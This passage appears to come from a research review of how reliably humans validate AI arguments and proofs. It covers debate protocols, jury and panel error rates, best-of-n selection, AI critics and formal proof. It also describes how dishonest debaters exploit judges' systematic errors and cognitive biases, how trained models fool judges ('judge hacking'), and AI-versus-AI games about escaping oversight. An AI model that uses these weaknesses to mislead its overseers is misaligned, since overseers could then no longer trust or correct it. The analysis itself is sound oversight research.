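Repeatedly splitting a proof in half keeps ρ at 2 for each split, but the guaranteed reward shrinks with every level of splitting. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. For a 128-step proof, which takes seven levels, this minimum is 1/256, while a single reward can be close to 1. The actual average might be higher, but training could have trouble detecting such a small signal. The protocol therefore looks better suited to conclusions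 that rest on many separate pieces of evidence than to long proofs.

Only an honest prover's argument needs to be stable. Bob can still win on average against a wrong argument that is unstable or obfuscated, using computation comparable to Alice's. The protocol rejects some sound arguments in order to let fewer wrong ones through, which is the safer error. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Bob may still lose on any particular one. The bound on his computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims at each split. One factor in the bound is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

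An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. No one seems to have tested the protocol with human participants, and UK AISI lists this as future work.

### Juries and the judge's own errors

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a human answer, which the theorem assumes is correct. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata showing that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

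The addition example shows why a low error rate may not be enough. Suppose the judge misreads 1% of the numbers, or about ten of the 1,024. Alice's total is right, but Bob knows which numbers the judge misreads. In every round, he picks the half that contains one particular misread number, until only that number is left. The judge then wrongly decides that Alice has misstated it, so Bob can win every time.

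Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a jury of varied judges could reduce this risk. Judges who misread different numbers would outvote one another's mistakes. But if a number is badly written and all the judges misread it, a larger jury gives the same wrong verdict. The groups of three in Carro's experiment had a milder form of this problem when most members shared a false belief. The debaters in that experiment had to defend assigned statements, so they could not seek out claims that judges tend to get wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a jury would cope with a debater who did.

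Another proposal, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, changes the rules of the debate so that Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to a small share of all possible questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors. Her claim about the exact total would fail, because changing one number changes the total, but a claim that most of the numbers are above 10 might survive. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the proposal leaves open what happens when they have less.

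## How reliable human validation is across the cases, and what oversight protocols need

The miss rates in the table below range from zero to 75%, depending on the reader, the text and the flaws in it. An empty cell means the studies give no figure.

| Validators | What they judged | How the truth was known | Miss rate | False rejection rate or agreement | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
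| Undergraduates | Short proofs | Researchers' analysis | 25% to 52% | 0% to 39% false rejections | Almost none |
| Research mathematicians | The same proofs | Researchers' analysis | 0 of 60 verdicts | 30% false rejections | Reader ahead |
| Medical reviewers | Full papers | Planted errors | 24% to 41% of bad papers, 66% to 75% of single errors | | Almost none |
| Olympiad graders | AI-written competition proofs | Official solutions, second grader | About 8%, inferred | 90.4% agreement | Small, reader probably ahead |
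| Specialist referees | AI proofs of unpublished theorems | Contributors' solutions | | Agreed on pass or fail in 24 of 24 clear cases | Small |
| Reviewers of OpenAI's results | Proofs of open problems | Lean proofs | | One false alarm in 18 reviews | Author solved what specialists had not |
| Non-experts questioning a chatbot | Answers in law, medicine and Lojban | Answer key | 62.5% | About 18% false rejections | Reader lacks expertise |
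| Paid evaluators | Answers and programs | Answer key, tests | 30% to 47% before training on approval, 48% to 70% after | | Reader lacks time |
| Judges of AI debates | Two opposing statements | Statements written as true or false | 42% | | Reader lacks knowledge |

A debate judge who picks the false statement also rejects the true one, so the 42% covers both kinds of mistake.

The table shouldn't be read as a ranking of the validators, because how well people catch flaws depends about as much on the kind of flaw as on who is reading. Sommerhoff and Ufer's university students failed to reject 15% of arguments that only gave examples and 76% of circular ones. A different choice of flaws could have moved the same students from near the top of the table to the bottom.

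The rates are also probably too low, because an experimenter can count only the flaws that somebody has found. The answer keys also depend on human validation. Before First Proof's June round, a single expert refereed each contributor's own solution, and Abouzaid and colleagues report that some contributors revised their solutions as a result.

### What the cases have in common

In most of the cases, readers were better at checking single statements than the reasoning that connected them. Students accepted arguments that had correct algebra but proved the converse or assumed the conclusion. People who read AI explanations overlooked about 61% of missing steps but only a third of contradictions. Even the mathematicians in Weber's study immediately accepted more than half of the statements they read, without comment. Accepting statements this quickly may be reasonable in a familiar proof by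 a colleague, but the AI systems in First Proof often wrote least about the hardest steps.

People seem to do better when someone directs them to a particular step, as the Seldens' interviewer did. But the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the only direct comparison between judging a whole proof and judging a named error used AI models.

Experts disagreed much more about gaps than about clear mistakes. They may also have disagreed more often in First Proof than the editors' summaries suggest. When Barkallah and colleagues built their benchmark from the June solutions, they left out one system's work and then every solution the referees disagreed on. That left 16 of roughly 30 solutions, 13 of them flawed. Some of these disagreements were probably about whether a sound proof needed small corrections.

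Miss rates were lowest when trained readers checked short texts without a strict time limit. They were highest when people were hurried or did not know the subject, and when the answers came from a model trained on human approval. No study varied all these conditions, so nobody can say how much each contributes. The effect of training a model on approval is the easiest to isolate, because Wen's team compared answers from before and after training under the same time limits. The miss rate rose by 18 to 24 points, but flaws in that training make it unclear how typical the rise is.

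### What an acceptance is worth

These rates can be used to estimate roughly how far to trust an argument that a validator has accepted. The olympiad graders are an example of good validators, with an inferred miss rate of 8% and no false rejections, as that calculation assumed. The mathematicians' miss rate was zero, but it covers only three flawed arguments. The people who questioned a chatbot in *Confirmation bias* are an example of poor validators, since they accepted 62.5% of wrong answers and rejected about 18% of right ones.

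| Share sound before checking | Share sound after acceptance, 8% miss rate | Share sound after acceptance, 62.5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 50% | 93% | 57% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |

The poor validator's judgment adds almost nothing to the base rate. The good one helps a great deal, but at a base rate of 10%, about four in ten of the arguments they accept are still flawed. Base rates vary this widely in practice. In First Proof's third round, five systems attempted the same ten problems and got between none and nine right. Any solution a referee accepted from the worst system would have been wrong, however good the referee was.

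The 99% may be too optimistic, because people may miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper about supervising AI output where mistakes are costly, cites research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. If 90% of arguments were sound and the miss rate rose from 8% to 40%, the share of accepted arguments with a flaw would rise from about 0.9% to 4.3%.

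The number of cases to review also matters. In an example from the same paper, AI triples the number of applications a review agency receives, while improved screening halves its error rate. The agency still makes 50% more harmful approvals than before.

### Panels and shared blind spots

An obvious way to lower the miss rate is to use more validators. If k reviewers each miss a share m of flaws, independently, and any one of them can reject an argument, the panel misses m^k. Now suppose that a share h of flaws is invisible to all of them, and that each reviewer misses any other flaw with probability q. The panel then misses

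h + (1 − h)q^k.

The first term does not shrink as k grows. The table uses a miss rate of 30% for a single reviewer, about what Wen's evaluators missed in programs before training.

| Reviewers | No shared blind spot | 5% of flaws invisible to all | 15% of flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5.1% | 15.0% |

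A panel also loses much of its benefit if some flaws are harder to see than others. The students in Sommerhoff and Ufer's study failed to reject the three flawed arguments 15%, 53% and 76% of the time, an average of 48%. If five independent reviewers each had a 48% chance of missing any flaw, all five would miss it 2.5% of the time. With the students' actual rates, all five would miss the flaw about 10% of the time, averaged across the three arguments, and roughly six in seven of the arguments that got past them would be circular.

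AI juries have this problem as well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which an AI judge called Jev was confidently wrong according to the answer key. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three other AI models was the same wrong answer. The key may be mistaken in some of these cases, but independent judges would not have agreed so often on real errors. Nie and colleagues had one model judge the same solutions up to 64 times, and the share of flawed solutions it caught levelled off well before the last vote.

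A different kind of check should therefore help more than another reader of the same kind. Searching for counterexamples can show someone that a theorem is false even if they found its proof convincing. Another check is to use the result. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how other mathematicians have built new examples from the construction in chapter 3 of OpenAI's August manuscript, which required them to work with its mechanism rather than just read it.

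A panel in which any member can reject an argument also rejects sound arguments more often, so it is better for an objection to trigger a closer check of the disputed step than to be enough to reject the argument.

### Keeping the first accepted answer

An AI system can produce many candidate solutions to the same problem, and a developer may keep generating them until a validator accepts one. When the system can almost never solve the problem, many of the accepted solutions will be wrong.

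Suppose a system attempts 500 easier problems and 500 hard ones, and its proofs are sound for half of the easier problems and 1% of the hard ones. The validator accepts every sound proof, but also accepts 8% of the flawed ones.

| | One attempt per problem | Attempts until one is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems: sound proofs accepted | 250 | 463 |
| Easier problems: flawed proofs accepted | 20 | 37 |
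| Hard problems: sound proofs accepted | 5 | 56 |
| Hard problems: flawed proofs accepted | 40 | 444 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are flawed | 19% | 48% |

The validator is equally good in both columns. With one attempt per problem, most hard problems get no accepted proof. With unlimited attempts, every hard problem eventually gets an accepted proof, after about 11 tries on average, but nearly nine in ten of these accepted proofs are wrong.

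AI verifiers had a similar problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that searched for proofs, scored them with AI verifiers and submitted its selections to the official graders. Four proofs earned full marks. The other two, for problems 3 and 6, each earned one mark out of seven, although the verifiers had scored them higher. Those two problems are usually the hardest in the contest, so good candidate proofs were probably rare.

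For 95% of the accepted proofs of the hard problems above to be sound, the validator could accept only about one in 1,900 flawed proofs. None of the experiments on people is large enough to establish an error rate that low.

Counting the rejected attempts is a safeguard that takes less effort. If a validator accepts 8% of flawed proofs and about 9% of all submissions, nearly all the proofs they accept must be flawed. A supervisor who sees only the final proof cannot calculate this.

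### Direct approval and noisy judges

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) observes that oversight of AI systems still ends in human judgement, and calls the person making that judgement "fast becoming the weak link". According to UK AISI, scalable oversight methods aim to reduce harder problems to easier ones on which people are reliable. The methods differ in which judgement they leave to a person and in how much is known about how reliably people make it.

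Direct approval leaves the whole judgement to the person. Nearly all the rates in the first table measure this judgement, and they are poor except among the research mathematicians and the olympiad graders.

Some people reply that judges do not have to be reliable if developers use their verdicts only for training, because errors average out over many verdicts. There is good evidence for this when errors are random. An image classifier can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is the most common for each image. The people who questioned a chatbot approved about 82% of right answers and 62.5% of wrong ones, so over thousands of verdicts a model would still get more reward on average for right answers.

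But averaging helps only if people accept sound arguments more often than every kind of flawed argument a model might write. Of Inglis and Alcock's 18 students, 11 accepted the sound proof and 11 accepted the proof of the converse. Collecting more verdicts from students like these would not show which proof was sound. In Sommerhoff and Ufer's study, 82% of the university students accepted the sound proof and 76% failed to reject the circular one. A circular argument is much easier to write than a proof, so a model trained on such verdicts would probably learn to write circular arguments.

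*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction between random and systematic errors. A protocol can remove random errors by asking people more often, but it can avoid systematic ones only by asking different questions. The post also warns that an error rate depends on which questions people receive. Someone who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions might be wrong on most of the questions that a trained AI system steers them towards.

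A commenter on the post objects that nobody can measure the error rate on questions without known answers. One response is to give some of those questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and compare their verdicts with the original ones. That would catch mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but not mistakes that both teams make.

An experiment with AI judges shows how little averaging can achieve. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, using another model's verdicts as the reward. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy on new problems rose by at most about four points in any of 12 settings. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points. The reply about noise is therefore right about random errors, but the errors that matter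 most for training are mostly systematic.

### AI critics

A person using an AI critic still has to judge whether each reported error is real and serious, and whether the argument contains an error that the critic did not report.

People can sometimes judge correctly whether a reported error is real. Nie and colleagues say that human experts confirmed the mistakes their system found in 11 OpenAI preprints, and that the main conclusions survived the corrections. But experts also need to reject false reports, and measuring how well they do that would require mixing in some false reports and counting how many the experts confirmed. OpenAI's study of code review included invented bugs and measured people working with a critic, but none of the nine cases gives comparable rates for people checking proofs.

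The second judgement becomes more important as authors improve. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to identify solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut. Most of the judges' remaining errors were missed shortcuts on problems beyond their ability. A person checking a solution to such a problem would have to find the flaw without the critic's help, and the nine cases do not show how carefully people read after a critic has found nothing.

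### Debate

Debate leaves the judge to decide the point on which the two sides still disagree. In the main experiment by Carro and colleagues, about 42% of people chose the false statement after a debate. Under the original proposal, a debate should narrow the dispute to one small question that the judge can check, but the short debates in this experiment were not designed to do that. People might judge such a question much more reliably, but the experiment did not measure this. Debate also helps only when the debaters can find the flaw in an argument, which obfuscation prevents.

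The style of an argument can also change a judge's verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they had an AI model rewrite one side's later speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or *anchoring*, which means giving too much weight to information the judge saw early on.

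The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers rewrote the honest and dishonest sides equally often, so this shift is a systematic error unrelated to which side was honest. If only the dishonest side had used these styles in Carro's main experiment, the same shift would have cut accuracy from 57.6% to 49%, no better than guessing.

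The effect of ordinary jargon or padding may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. No single style had a statistically significant effect. If training taught both debaters the same tricks, the effects might also partly cancel out, though the judge would then have to read two padded arguments.

### Checking many small steps

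Another approach is to split an argument into steps that people can check one at a time. If each accepted step has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, an argument of n steps contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If a model got 99% of its steps right and nobody checked them, 63% of its 100-step arguments would contain an error. The table shows what happens when a validator checks every step, rejects no correct steps, and passes the whole argument.

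| Miss rate for a single step | 100 steps: chance of an error | 1,000 steps: chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 55% |
| 62.5% | 47% | More than 99% |

Splitting an argument into steps is therefore very useful for a 100-step argument if people miss few wrong steps, but longer arguments need a much lower miss rate. False rejections also add up. A validator who wrongly rejected 1% of sound steps would object to at least one step in about 63% of sound 100-step arguments, so the author must be able to answer objections.

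The closest measurement comes from the Hard2Verify dataset, in which specialists labelled solutions step by step. They marked 158 solutions as flawed, and a later recheck found five more. If all 158 were flawed and the recheck found everything the specialists had missed, they missed five of 163 flawed solutions, or about 3%. That is better than the 8% inferred for graders who gave a single verdict on each solution, but the problems and the people were also different, so checking each step may not be the reason.

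The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In a proof, one wrong definition can invalidate twenty steps, so errors cluster in fewer arguments. Shared errors are more dangerous with evidence, because twenty good safety test results look convincing but may be worth little more than one if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI systems' outputs will be more correlated than people's because the systems share weights, data and training. It also argues that existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

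Someone must also judge whether the steps do what the task required. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* gives the example of *bisection*, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. A solution can use bisection with no wrong steps and still avoid the analysis that the problem was meant to test. Of the solutions flagged by a checker that looked only for wrong steps, only about 42% used such a shortcut. A step-by-step check can also miss that a proof establishes the converse of the required statement, since every step may be valid. Students who read such a proof were poor at noticing this.

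### Formal proof

With formal proof, people no longer check the steps, but they still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Sienicki and Sienicki add a comparison between the published theorem and the broader achievement that its authors advertise. A theorem can be true and correctly formalised but less important, or less new, than its announcement suggests.

Xena counted about 38 of 290 OpenAI results (13%) whose Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. The nine cases include no figure for how often readers notice such mismatches. If readers missed a quarter of them and accepted every result whose code does state the main theorem, nearly 4% of the results they accepted would still lack a formal proof of the main claim.

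A formal checker's miss rate is close to zero, so a system can try a million proofs and keep the first one that passes. It could not safely use a human validator this way. But a search that large will also find any weakness in the statement or the checker, as happened with the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. People should therefore settle the statement before the search begins, and the system should not be able to change it. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis met this condition because it was already in Lean's shared library.

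### How success falls as the gap grows

The human experiments cover only scattered capability gaps on different tasks, so they cannot show how fast miss rates rise as the gap widens. The best-known published estimates come from Engels and colleagues, who had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight. The researchers rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score equivalent to winning about one game in 11.

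The researchers measured how each side's skill at a game changed with general ability, then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
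| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other cases, but a judge who guessed would succeed half the time. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability, while debaters did not become better at winning. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more than the Guards, mainly by making their backdoors more likely to work. It did not make the working backdoors harder to detect.

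The estimates allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so five stages with a 90% chance of success each will all succeed only 59% of the time. Adding stages can still help because each then covers a smaller gap in ability. A single stage generally works best when the overseen system has the advantage even over an overseer of equal ability.

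Engels and colleagues also consider an organisation that repeats the process and cannot recover from a failure. If each repetition has a 1% chance of failure, the organisation is more likely than not to fail within 69 repetitions.

None of these figures is a human miss rate, because all the Guards were AI models. The researchers prompted the Houdinis to be deceptive but did not train them for it, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. The ratings of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the reply they prefer, so the ratings partly measure how well a model pleases people.

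It is also unclear whether the gap is the right thing to measure. In Wang's experiment, how thoroughly a model came to fool its judge depended on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over the model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what a theory based on the gap predicts. But 12 settings were too few to distinguish between the two explanations, and nearly all of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

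People's abilities will change much more slowly than those of AI systems. If miss rates depend mainly on the validator's own ability, they might level off as AI authors become more capable. If they depend on the gap in ability between validator and author, they will keep rising unless people get better tools.
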